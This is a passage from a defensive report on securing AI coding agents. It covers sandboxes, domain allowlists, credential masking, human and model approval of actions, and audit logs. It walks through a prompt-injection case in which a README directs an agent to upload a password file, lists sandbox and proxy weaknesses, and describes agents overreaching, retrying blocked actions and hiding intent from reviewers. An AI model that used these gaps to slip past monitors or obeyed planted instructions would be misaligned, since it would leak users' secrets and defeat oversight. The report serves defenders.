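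The first version didn't restrict network access well. Windows Firewall requires administrator rights, so this version relied on environment variables that pointed programs to a dead address. Many ordinary tools read these variables and failed to connect, as intended, but a program could ignore them and open its own connection. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" and says that plenty of well-meaning software would have got around it too.

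On Windows, the current version of Codex runs commands under one of two local accounts that it creates during setup, which an administrator has to approve. A firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from the offline account, and the other account is for commands that may use the network. OpenAI created the accounts for the firewall, but they may also help the SOC, because Windows should record the agent's commands under them instead of under the developer's account. That would make the commands easier to attribute than on a Mac.

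Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows, so commands there run without one. Anthropic tells Windows users to run Claude Code in WSL2, a Linux environment inside Windows. If an administrator requires the sandbox, Claude Code exits at startup on native Windows, so a company that uses several operating systems has to configure that setting separately for each.

### Containers and virtual machines

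A company can also put the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine instead of restricting each command. Anthropic notes that this also confines file tools, MCP servers and hooks. A container shares the core of the host's operating system, while a virtual machine runs its own, so a virtual machine is generally harder to break out of but uses more memory and takes longer to start. With either, the agent can reach only the files copied into or connected to it. If these don't include the developer's home folder, the agent can't read the keys stored there.

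Docker (2026) argues that controls have to be in the layer where the agent runs, because a clever prompt can get around advisory rules. Docker sells sandboxes for agents and so benefits from this argument, but OpenAI's experience with network variables on Windows supports it.

A container protects the host computer much better than it protects what is inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without restrictions in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's login. It recommends this setup only for trusted code. Codex's Linux sandbox may also not start if the container lacks certain capabilities. An agent with access to Docker's control socket effectively has access to the host.

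Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports in its documentation how often its sandbox stops attacks. Users can check that either sandbox is on. Codex has a command that runs any program inside the sandbox, and on macOS it can log what the sandbox blocked. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a file in the home folder and confirming that the attempt fails. Such checks would catch a missing component or a wrong setting, but not a flaw in the sandbox itself.

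### Networks

Some agents need the network, for example to install packages, so a company has to decide which destinations to permit. OpenAI's published policy for its staff automatically allows Microsoft's login page and OpenAI's subdomains. It blocks pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. If one Codex rule allows a domain and another denies it, Codex blocks the domain.

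On an individual machine, Codex has one setting that gives commands network access and another that turns on the proxy, the program that applies the domain rules. If only the proxy is on, commands still can't connect to anything, but if only network access is on, they can connect to any domain. A developer who turns on network access to install a package may not realise that the domain rules don't yet apply.

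Claude Code's sandbox forces all network traffic through a proxy, which runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox and checks each host's name before passing the connection on. On Linux, commands run in a separate network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except to the proxy. A program that ignores the proxy therefore fails to connect, whereas it would have connected in the first version of OpenAI's Windows sandbox.

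This strictness inconveniences developers. Most database clients don't use the proxy, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox, even to an allowed host. Anthropic's remedy is to run such programs outside the sandbox, which also removes their file restrictions. If such a program runs a script in the project folder, the agent can edit the script first and have its changes run outside the sandbox.

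Both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that checking host names has limits. Anthropic's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so it can't distinguish a software download from a stolen password being sent out. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains such as github.com gives an attacker somewhere to send data, and that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts that aren't on the list. OpenAI checks that an allowed name doesn't resolve to a private address, but says this only reduces the risk of redirection. Anthropic recommends a proxy that inspects traffic for companies that need stronger guarantees, and OpenAI recommends additional controls lower in the network.

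The agent can search the web even when its commands have no network access. By default, Codex takes results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, and OpenAI requires this setting for its own staff. An attacker who plants instructions on a page can't reach the agent until the page enters the index. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. If a user gives Codex full access, web search switches to live results by default, so the agent loses this protection along with the sandbox.

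### Credentials

The simplest way to protect a password from an agent is to keep it where the agent can't get it. OpenAI's staff configuration stores Codex's own login, and its logins to MCP servers, in the operating system's encrypted keyring instead of an ordinary file. This doesn't protect keys and passwords that developers leave elsewhere, because the default sandboxes of Codex and Claude Code let commands read most of the computer. Claude Code also has no built-in list of credential files to block, so an administrator has to name each one.

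Claude Code can protect a credential in two ways once someone has listed it. It can deny access, so that commands can't read the file or find the variable, or it can mask the credential, so that commands can log in without holding the real value. For example, if a variable contains a GitHub token, a command in the sandbox sees only a placeholder. The proxy swaps in the real token when the command contacts GitHub's API. If the command sends the variable's contents anywhere else, the recipient gets the placeholder.

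Masking requires the proxy to decrypt traffic to make the swap, a feature Anthropic describes as experimental. An administrator can also mask part of a file with a pattern that matches the secret. If the pattern finds nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the real file readable, so a small change in the file's format can expose the password. Both protections apply only to sandboxed shell commands. If the agent opens the file with its built-in tool, it gets the real password, which then goes to the model provider in the next prompt.

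In Codex's cloud version, secrets are available during setup, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work. This prevents the agent from leaking them, but it also means the agent can't run tests that need them.

Short-lived tokens are useful when the agent does need access. A token that expires after an hour stops working by itself, while an ordinary key works until somebody cancels it, usually after noticing a theft. However, automated software can do a lot in an hour, and the token's safety also depends on the program that issues replacements. If the agent can request a new token at any time, an attacker who controls the agent can do the same.

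Giving the agent its own identity limits what it can do in that hour. A company might give the agent a cluster account that can read server status but not secrets such as passwords. The agent could then run "kubectl get" to check on servers, but the cluster would reject any request for secrets, however the agent worded it. The cluster's logs would also name the agent instead of the developer. As McDaniel's warning about stray keys implies, this works only if the agent can't find the developer's own credentials in a nearby file.

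### Approved MCP servers

An allowlist restricts agents to MCP servers that the company has approved. Elastic found that its developers' agents used more than 300 MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users each. With an allowlist, its security team would have had to review those roughly 260 servers or block them.

An allowlist typically identifies a server by its name, the command that starts it or its web address, none of which establishes what the server does. A start command may fetch the newest version of a program each time, and the operator of a remote server can change what it does without changing its address. Even a server that works as intended can deliver malicious text. For example, an agent that reads support tickets through an approved server will also read any malicious instructions that customers put in them.

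Codex also requires approval for every call to a tool whose own description marks it as destructive. This helps with well-made servers, but a careless or malicious server author can leave the mark off.

Anthropic notes that when a plugin bundles a server, Claude Code adds the plugin's name to the names of the server's tools. A hook written for the server's ordinary name then never runs.

### A README that asks for a password

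In the earlier prompt injection example, a library's README told AI assistants to send the project's settings file to an outside address. Suppose that file contains a database password and the agent is Claude Code, running on a Linux laptop with the sandbox on. An administrator has locked the list of allowed domains. The model follows the README's instruction, and the agent requests a shell command that reads the file and uploads it.

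| Layer | What happens to the upload |
|---|---|
| Command rules | Stopped only if a rule covers the program and the form of command that the agent uses |
| Blocking hook | Stopped if the script recognises the file or the address; goes ahead if the script crashes and the hook fails open |
| Sandbox file limits | Not stopped, because commands can read the project folder unless somebody has denied access to this file |
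| Domain allowlist | Stopped, because the address isn't on the list |
| Masked password | Not stopped, but the attacker receives a placeholder |
| Short-lived password | Not stopped, but the password soon expires |
| MCP allowlist | Not involved, because the text came from a file |

The domain allowlist is the only layer that reliably stops this upload, because it works without detecting that the file is secret or the instruction hostile. It is reliable only when the administrator's lock is in place. Without the lock, Claude Code would normally ask the developer about the new address or refer the decision to a second model, and in the mode that skips permission checks it would allow the connection.

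The result also depends on where and how the README says to send the password. If the address belongs to a domain that the company allows, the proxy lets the upload through. If the README says to use an MCP server or Claude Code's own web tool, the sandbox's domain list doesn't apply. Anthropic warns more generally that any isolation setup with network access can leak data that the agent can read.

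A command rule can undo the protection. Suppose a developer has allowed every command that begins with the name of a common download program, and the agent uses that program for the upload. The proxy blocks the connection, but the agent may then ask to retry the command outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, the developer's rule also allows the retry, so the upload goes ahead without a prompt or a check against the domain list. An administrator who locks the domain list therefore also needs to turn off these retries.

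## Who approves an action, a person or a model

Until the spring of 2026, Claude Code and Codex generally asked the developer to decide on any agent request that no rule covered, such as a retry outside the sandbox. Both can now use an automatic reviewer instead, and Claude Code does so by default on several plans.

### From asking every time to never asking

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code. In Manual mode the agent can read files freely, but Claude Code stops for approval before most edits, shell commands and network requests. Accept-edits mode also lets the agent change files in the project and run simple file commands. In plan mode the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and Claude Code normally blocks edits until the developer approves the proposal. In auto mode the automatic reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier, approves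 or blocks actions.

The other two modes almost never prompt the user. In dontAsk mode, Claude Code refuses any action that would have needed a prompt, which suits a build pipeline. In bypassPermissions mode, it runs nearly every action immediately, and Anthropic recommends this only inside isolated containers and virtual machines. Deny rules still apply in both modes.

Codex has separate settings for the approval policy and the sandbox. OpenAI says that under the "untrusted" policy, Codex runs only known-safe read operations without approval. Under "on-request", the agent works freely inside the sandbox and needs approval to leave it. The "never" policy turns off prompts but leaves the sandbox in place, so with a read-only sandbox the agent can inspect code but not change it. A "granular" policy keeps prompts for some kinds of request and automatically rejects others.

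Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and opened it to all users in July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode has been the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August. In Anthropic's September documentation, Enterprise and API users still started in Manual mode, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that from version 2.1.283 interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan. A company can set the starting mode in its managed settings, but developers can still switch to auto mode unless the administrator disables it.

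### What a person sees at a prompt

The developer sees the command or edit the agent has requested and can approve it once, refuse it or approve something broader. OpenAI says the broader choice in Codex covers that type of action for the rest of the session. Claude Code has a "don't ask again" option for shell commands. Since version 2.1.247, its shell prompts can also include an option that approves the command and switches the session to auto mode, which removes most further prompts.

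A person asked to approve a command often has only its text to judge by, the same information a command rule uses. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who tells the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled tool, which also overwrites one of the project's source files. In a second case, a database migration command also drops three tables. Auto mode allowed both commands, which were exactly what the user had requested, and a developer would probably have approved them too.

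The paper's remedy is to run the command in a sandbox and give the approving model a short report of what changed. In the second case the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough for the model to block the command. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and that over time they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Neither number proves carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

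Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

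The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own production database might do better. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. Neither objection easily explains why refusals became rarer as prompts accumulated, since the testers had just as little at stake at the beginning.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Some of this decline in care may be reasonable, since two interviewees said they grant more permissions as they get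 to know a particular agent.

These answers are self-reported and may understate carelessness, and the sample was recruited partly through the researchers' contacts and social media. More than three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Outside the approval prompt, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result once it has finished.

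Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off some approval prompts, either by using bypassPermissions mode or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people were much more alert. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, purchases and private data. Seven went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a reviewing model, and a third set rules in advance to allow, ask about or never permit each kind of consequence.

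The group with rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group asked to approve each action and 14.5 points less than the model. Yan's counts imply that the group with rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, the model about 54%, and the group asked to approve each action about 60%. Participants in the group with rules had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved most of the overreach when the prompt appeared.

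People did at least as well as a model in Yan's study but far worse than one in Anthropic's. The frequency of bad requests may explain much of the gap. More than a third of the prompts shown to Yan's participants contained a bad request, and the descriptions were written for lay readers. Anthropic's testers saw only one bad request in an entire session. Developers' working conditions are closer to those of Anthropic's testers.

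### How Codex's Auto-review decides

When Codex's sandbox blocks an agent from downloading a package it needs, the agent can ask to run the command outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, if Auto-review is turned on, Codex sends that request to a separate reviewer agent instead of the developer. It does the same for edits outside the permitted folders and for MCP tool calls that need approval. Actions that the sandbox already allows get no review.

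The reviewer receives the exact request and a condensed transcript, which typically contains the developer's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their output, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks to get more information, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

It then weighs the risk against what the developer has authorised. Low- and medium-risk actions can go ahead if policy allows them. A high-risk action can go ahead only if the user has sufficiently authorised it and no deny rule matches it. The policy forbids critical-risk actions. A company can replace part of this policy with its own text through managed settings.

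When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex tells the agent why and instructs it to find a materially safer approach or ask the user, and not to pursue the same result through a workaround. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. If the reviewer times out or hits another error, the action doesn't run. After a timeout, Codex also tells the agent that the timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe. The developer can approve a refused action for one retry, which goes back to the reviewer with the approval noted. The reviewer can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

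### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code sends more kinds of action to its classifier because auto mode doesn't depend on a sandbox. It applies the permission rules first, then approves read-only actions and most edits inside the project. The classifier handles the rest, including most shell commands and network requests. When Claude Code enters auto mode, it sets aside broad allow rules, such as one that permits every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

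The classifier receives the developer's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls other than read-only lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or tool results. In the README example, it would receive the call to upload the settings file to an unfamiliar address that the developer never mentioned, but not the text that prompted the upload. A separate check scans tool results for hostile instructions before they reach the agent, and adds a warning if it finds any.

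According to Anthropic, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second examines the same material with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision. The classifier also enforces limits that the developer states in conversation, such as "don't push". But it rereads these limits from the conversation each time, so they can be lost when Claude Code compresses the session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must hold.

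When the classifier blocks an action, the agent in most sessions since version 2.1.208 receives the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" instead of an explanation. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the developer. In an unattended run, Claude Code skips the blocked action and the agent continues with the task. If Claude Code can't read the classifier's response, it refuses the action.

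OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what a reviewer should read. Suppose a developer says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. A reviewer that sees tool output can check whether the ID came from a query that listed the developer's jobs. Anthropic's classifier doesn't see tool output, so it can't tell whether the agent looked the ID up or invented it. But a reviewer that reads tool output also reads any hostile text in it. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier did worse on its test of actions beyond the user's request.

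### Published error rates

A reviewer can err by letting a harmful action through (a false negative) or by stopping a harmless one (a false positive). The figures for Auto-review come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that gives no sample sizes.

| Reviewer | Test set | Size | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
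| Auto mode | Tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Stopped 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Auto mode | Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto mode | Dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Auto-review | Requests by OpenAI staff's agents to leave the sandbox | Not given | Refused 0.9% |
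| Auto-review | Synthetic actions beyond the user's request | Not given | Missed 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injection, three attack types | Not given | Missed 0.7% |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday work because it comes from actions agents really attempted. It is also the least certain, since it is based on 52 cases and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier was running on Sonnet 4.6, while Claude Code now uses Sonnet 5 by default.

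The first stage of Anthropic's classifier alone missed 6.6% of harmful actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut false positives to 0.4% but missed more harmful actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier took that as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

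Trębacz and colleagues measured OpenAI's 0.9% refusal rate on requests that users had approved. If some users approved out of habit, some of those refusals may have been correct. The 0.7% miss rate covers attacks that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. Adding destructive deletions and data tampering raises it to 9.8%, although OpenAI says the reviewer mostly let those cases through because they weren't serious enough to block.

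Results from outside tests vary widely. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on a stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. These misses are weak evidence about the classifier's judgement, but they are still failures for a company deciding whether to rely on auto mode.

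Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Even with all of Claude Code's checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models on average, so auto mode's classifier had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. Auto-review's effect is clearer, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access.

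### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer checks N actions, of which a share p are harmful. It misses a share m of the harmful actions and stops a share f of the harmless ones. Then:

- harmful actions let through = N × p × m
- harmless actions stopped = N × (1 − p) × f

With Anthropic's rates, m is 0.17 and f is 0.004. For 10,000 checked actions the results are:

| Harmful share p | Harmful actions | Let through | Harmless actions stopped | Share of stops that were right |
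|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.17 | 40 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 1% | 100 | 17 | 40 | 68% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 170 | 36 | 96% |

The number of harmful actions let through rises in proportion to p, while the number of harmless actions stopped barely changes. The two numbers are equal when p is about 2.3%. If p is 0.1%, five out of six stops are mistakes. A developer who keeps overriding mistaken stops may start to override all of them, so approval fatigue could return in a milder form.

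A company can't work out p from either developer's published rates. It also can't easily infer p from its own refusals, because a tenfold rise in p, from 0.01% to 0.1%, raises total refusals only from about 41 to 48. Reading the refused actions would let the company tell these two cases apart, but it wouldn't identify the harmful actions that went through.

Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, while auto mode missed 11% of the same commands. At these rates, when p is 0.1%, a person would let through 8.6 of the ten harmful actions and auto mode would let through 1.1.

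With OpenAI's rates and the same p, Auto-review would let through about one harmful action and stop about 90 harmless ones per 10,000 reviews. These figures don't allow a fair ranking of the two products, because Codex sends fewer actions for review. In OpenAI's illustrative breakdown, only 720 of 10,000 actions reached the reviewer, so 10,000 reviews would correspond to roughly 139,000 actions. The calculation also excludes harm that an agent does inside the sandbox.

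The formula also counts each action once, but an agent may try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. Attempts at the same goal aren't independent, since a classifier that refuses one will probably refuse a similar one. Retries are still a good reason for both products to limit repeated refusals.

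### Whether a model should replace the prompt

A prompt that people approve by habit adds little protection, and it can lead them to remove checks altogether. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own Codex users had allowed every command that begins with "python". A reviewer that misses one harmful action in six is a large improvement over those settings. In Anthropic's review of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However, a model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own modes.

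The main technical objection is that a reviewing model may miss the same problems the agent misses. Backslash Security, a security vendor, accepts that auto mode is better than manual approval but questions whether one model can guard another. In both Auto-review and auto mode, the reviewing model and the agent come from the same developer, so they may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. OpenAI says that an agent hiding its intent could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

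A human reviewer doesn't necessarily catch the dangerous commands that a model misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six of the 116 that auto mode missed, about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The commands that were hard for the model seem to have been hard for people too. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

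The other objection is about responsibility. When a developer approves a command at a prompt, the company can record that a named person accepted the risk, whereas nobody knowingly accepts the risk of a specific action that a model approves. At most, someone agreed to let a model review actions in general, and perhaps nobody did even that if auto mode was the default. A developer who clicks by reflex has hardly given informed consent either, but a company can at least make the decision to use a model reviewer explicit. An administrator can choose which reviewers Codex may use, permit or disable auto mode in Claude Code, and record who made that choice and for which kinds of work.

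The programmer Simon Willison notes that the 89% result still lets 11% of dangerous commands through. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when a session touches production and checks each tool call by hand. A manager at Garner Health stops auto mode from approving messages to other people.

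The evidence justifies taking routine approvals away from people who see dozens of prompts a day. It doesn't show that a model is better than an attentive engineer who sees three prompts a day, all about production, because none of these studies tested that. In Claude Code, a company can require a person to approve those production actions by writing ask rules for them, which still force a prompt in auto mode. In unattended runs, nobody can answer the prompt, so the company should use deny rules to forbid those actions.

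## What the audit record contains and what it leaves out

When an agent's action has done harm, an investigator needs to know who acted, what they did, why, and who or what approved it. No single log records all of this. The agent software can report each tool call and approval as telemetry, and a record-only hook can keep a separate copy of the calls. The model's provider can keep the conversation that reached its servers. Computers, code hosts and cloud services log the resulting changes.

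| Source | Who acted | What happened | Why | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own telemetry | The signed-in account, or only an installation code if there is no account | Each tool call and its outcome; commands and file paths if an administrator turns them on | The developer's prompt, if an administrator turns it on | A person, a hook or a setting, but often not which setting |
| Hook that records metadata | The computer's user, their email address and the machine | Commands, file paths and MCP servers | Nothing | Nothing |
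| Provider's compliance logs | The company account | Prompts and responses; for Claude Code, also tool calls and their results | The prompt and, for Claude Code, the text the agent read | No documented field |
| Endpoint logs | The operating system account | Processes, file changes and connections | Nothing | Nothing |
| Code host and cloud logs | The account or key; GitHub also marks agents | Changes to the code or the service | Little, unless the entry links to a session | Nothing about single tool calls |

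If an agent runs "npm test", the agent's telemetry records only that command. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records every program the test script then starts, including any downloader. But EDR has no record of a command the developer refused, because the command never ran. Investigators therefore usually need at least two of these sources and a way to match their entries.

### One Claude Code session

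In the earlier task, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", the agent might edit the file and then ask to reset a database, which the developer refuses. Claude Code's telemetry would then include the events below. The table shortens identifiers and leaves out requests to the model.

| Event | prompt.id | tool_use_id | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| user_prompt | P1 | | Length 32 characters, text redacted |
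| tool_decision | P1 | T1 | Bash (a shell command), accept, source "config" |
| tool_result | P1 | T1 | Bash, duration and size of the output |
| tool_decision | P1 | T2 | Edit, accept, source "user_temporary" |
| tool_result | P1 | T2 | Edit, success |
| tool_decision | P1 | T3 | Bash, reject, source "user_reject" |

According to Anthropic, Claude Code assigns the same prompt.id to every event that follows from one prompt. An analyst with one of these events can filter on that value to find the others. The tool_use_id links each decision to its result. T3 has no result because Claude Code sends one only for calls that ran.

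The analyst sorts events by timestamp, then uses a counter called event.sequence to order those with the same timestamp. The counter restarts with each Claude Code process, so in a resumed session a later event can have a lower number. If the agent hands part of the job to a subagent, recent versions record which agent made each call and which agent started that agent.

The analyst can now tell that a setting allowed T1, and that the developer approved T2 and refused T3. However, a user_prompt event doesn't prove that someone typed a prompt, because Claude Code also sends it for turns it starts on its own.

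The source "config" is even less specific, because it can mean an administrator's rule, the developer's own rule, the permission mode or auto mode's reviewer. If a developer chooses "don't ask again" for a command in March, Claude Code records the source of that choice as "user_permanent", but in an interactive terminal session it records "config" for every later call that matches the saved rule. An analyst investigating a June call has to find the March event to learn who accepted the risk.

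Version 2.1.301 added a field, classifier_verdict, that identifies decisions made by auto mode's reviewer. It also distinguishes most blocks from cases where the reviewer was unavailable, but a check that fails partway can still appear as a block.

### What Claude Code redacts by default

By default, the six events contain neither the developer's sentence nor the commands. T1 and T3 both appear as "Bash", so the record doesn't show that T1 ran tests and T3 would have reset a database. Calls to MCP servers that users set up themselves appear only as "mcp_tool". The events don't name the machine either, so an analyst can't simply look up the same minute in the EDR records unless an administrator has added a name on each computer.

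An administrator can add more with these settings:

| Setting | What it adds |
|---|---|
| OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS | The text of prompts, and of the model's replies unless the next setting excludes them |
| OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES | The text of the model's replies |
| OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS | Shell commands, file paths, web addresses, error messages, and the names of MCP servers and tools |
| OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT | File contents, command output, and MCP and web results, in traces only |
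| OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES | Everything Claude Code sends to the model, including the earlier conversation, and each response |

OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS is the most useful setting for most investigations because it logs the command that was run, not just the tool name "Bash". It includes shell commands in full but cuts other long arguments after 512 characters, so it won't preserve a large edit.

Traces, a separate kind of telemetry still in beta, show each step of a task with its timing. They don't record the output of a call that ended in an error, which is often the output an investigator wants. The raw requests are the most complete record, but each one repeats the conversation.

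### Codex's events and GitHub's logs

Codex sends a similar set of events once an administrator configures an export. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Observability* (2026), a practitioner's guide, lists a prompt event (redacted by default), a permission decision with its source, and the result of each tool call, all with a conversation identifier. When a conversation starts, Codex also records the approval policy, sandbox configuration and connected MCP servers, so an analyst can see which limits applied.

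Codex's result event includes an excerpt of the tool's output, whereas Claude Code's includes only the output's size by default. An excerpt helps explain a failure, but it could also put part of a password file in the log, even though the prompt is hidden. OpenAI says Codex can also log each connection that its network proxy allows or denies.

Vaughan reported in April 2026 that Codex sent no telemetry when it ran as an MCP server for another program. A company that uses Codex this way should test whether its own version sends telemetry.

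GitHub Copilot leaves its clearest record on GitHub. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes fields that mark the actor as an agent, name the person who initiated the action and identify the session. Copilot's commits also contain a permanent link to the session's logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). A reviewer who finds a puzzling change can follow the link to see why the agent made it. Claude Code records the identifier of each commit the agent makes if tool details are turned on, so its logs can be connected to commits in a similar way.

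GitHub's audit log records much less of what happens on a laptop. *Who was the agent acting on behalf of*, by the security firm Cantina, reports that the log omits the prompts users send to Copilot locally. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced a feature to fill this gap by sending prompts, responses and tool calls from Visual Studio Code and other editors to the customer's SIEM. For now, GitHub offers it only to enterprises with its managed user accounts or its data residency service.

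### Sessions that don't identify a person

When a developer signs in with a Claude account, each Claude Code event includes the developer's email address and account identifier. If Claude Code uses an API key, or reaches the model through Amazon Bedrock or another cloud provider, the events identify only the installation and the session, so an analyst can see that one installation made fifty calls but not whose installation it is.

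A company can add a user's name to the audit record through an environment variable. AWS describes the same method for small teams that send it Codex telemetry. For larger companies, it describes a set-up that takes the identity from the corporate sign-in system, which is better evidence because anyone who controls the variable can put any name in it. Anthropic's gateway also uses the sign-in identity, and Claude Code then ignores any user name set through the variable.

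Claude Tag has a shared identity, but Anthropic's logs can identify some of the people who used it. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, the logs identify the person who started a session, if Anthropic has recorded one, and in some cases the person who sent each message.

### The provider's copy of the conversation

Elastic counts more than 300 types of event in Anthropic's compliance logs, many of them administrative, such as sign-ins, role changes and new API keys. Elastic tells customers to get the agent's actions from telemetry. The administrative events still help explain those actions, for example when someone creates a key shortly before an agent uses it.

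Anthropic has also added transcripts of Claude Code sessions, initially as a beta announced in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. Anthropic's servers record the conversation as each request arrives, so customers don't have to install anything on the laptop. A transcript contains the prompts, the model's replies, the tool calls and the text of their results. If a README misled the agent, the README's text should be in the transcript, but Anthropic cuts each result after 10,000 bytes by default, so the reviewer may have to request more.

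The transcript records the conversation but not everything that happened on the machine. If the agent runs a script that deletes a folder without printing anything, the transcript shows the command but not the deletion. Timing is also imprecise, because all messages that Anthropic reconstructs from one request have the same timestamp. An analyst needs the telemetry to match a command to an EDR record by the second.

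OpenAI's *Governance* describes a comparable export for Codex that includes prompts, responses, the user, the time and the model. Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs*, documentation from a software vendor, notes that Codex's cloud tasks send no telemetry from a device. A company that uses these tasks therefore depends on OpenAI's logs.

Neither provider's export includes local sessions that authenticate with a plain API key. Anthropic's export also leaves out sessions that reach Claude through another cloud provider, Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's own cloud, and sessions covered by a zero data retention agreement. An automated job that uses an API key may therefore have no person's name in its telemetry and no transcript at the provider. Often nobody watches the job as it runs either, so companies should add its name and owner to the telemetry beforehand.

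### Elastic's recording hook for Cursor

Elastic built its own record of Cursor's actions with hooks and published the design. The hooks run a script of about 280 lines at 13 points in the agent's work, such as before and after a shell command, before the agent reads a file and after it edits one. The script receives Cursor's description of the event and adds a line to a log file on the machine. Each line includes the time, user, computer and model, along with the command, file path or MCP server involved. It also records whether the agent ran in the editor, on the command line or in a remote session.

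Several of these are blocking hooks, although Elastic never intends to block any action. Elastic uses them because they provide the most detail, and because Cursor reports file reads only through a blocking hook. To avoid delaying the developer, the script returns "allow" before it does any disk I/O. If the script then fails to write the log entry, the agent has already gone ahead with the action.

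Elastic's reason for failing open was partly practical. Its security team expected developers to uninstall anything that slowed them down.

The script writes some entries before a command runs. These entries don't prove that the command ran, because the developer may still have refused it at Cursor's own prompt, so an analyst should look for the matching entry written afterwards. The script's "allow" is automatic and doesn't show that anyone considered the command.

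Elastic also learned that a successful installation doesn't guarantee that records will arrive. Cursor reads its hook configuration only when it starts, so Elastic's deployment tool showed success on every machine while the log stayed empty. Elastic fixed this by prompting developers to restart Cursor.

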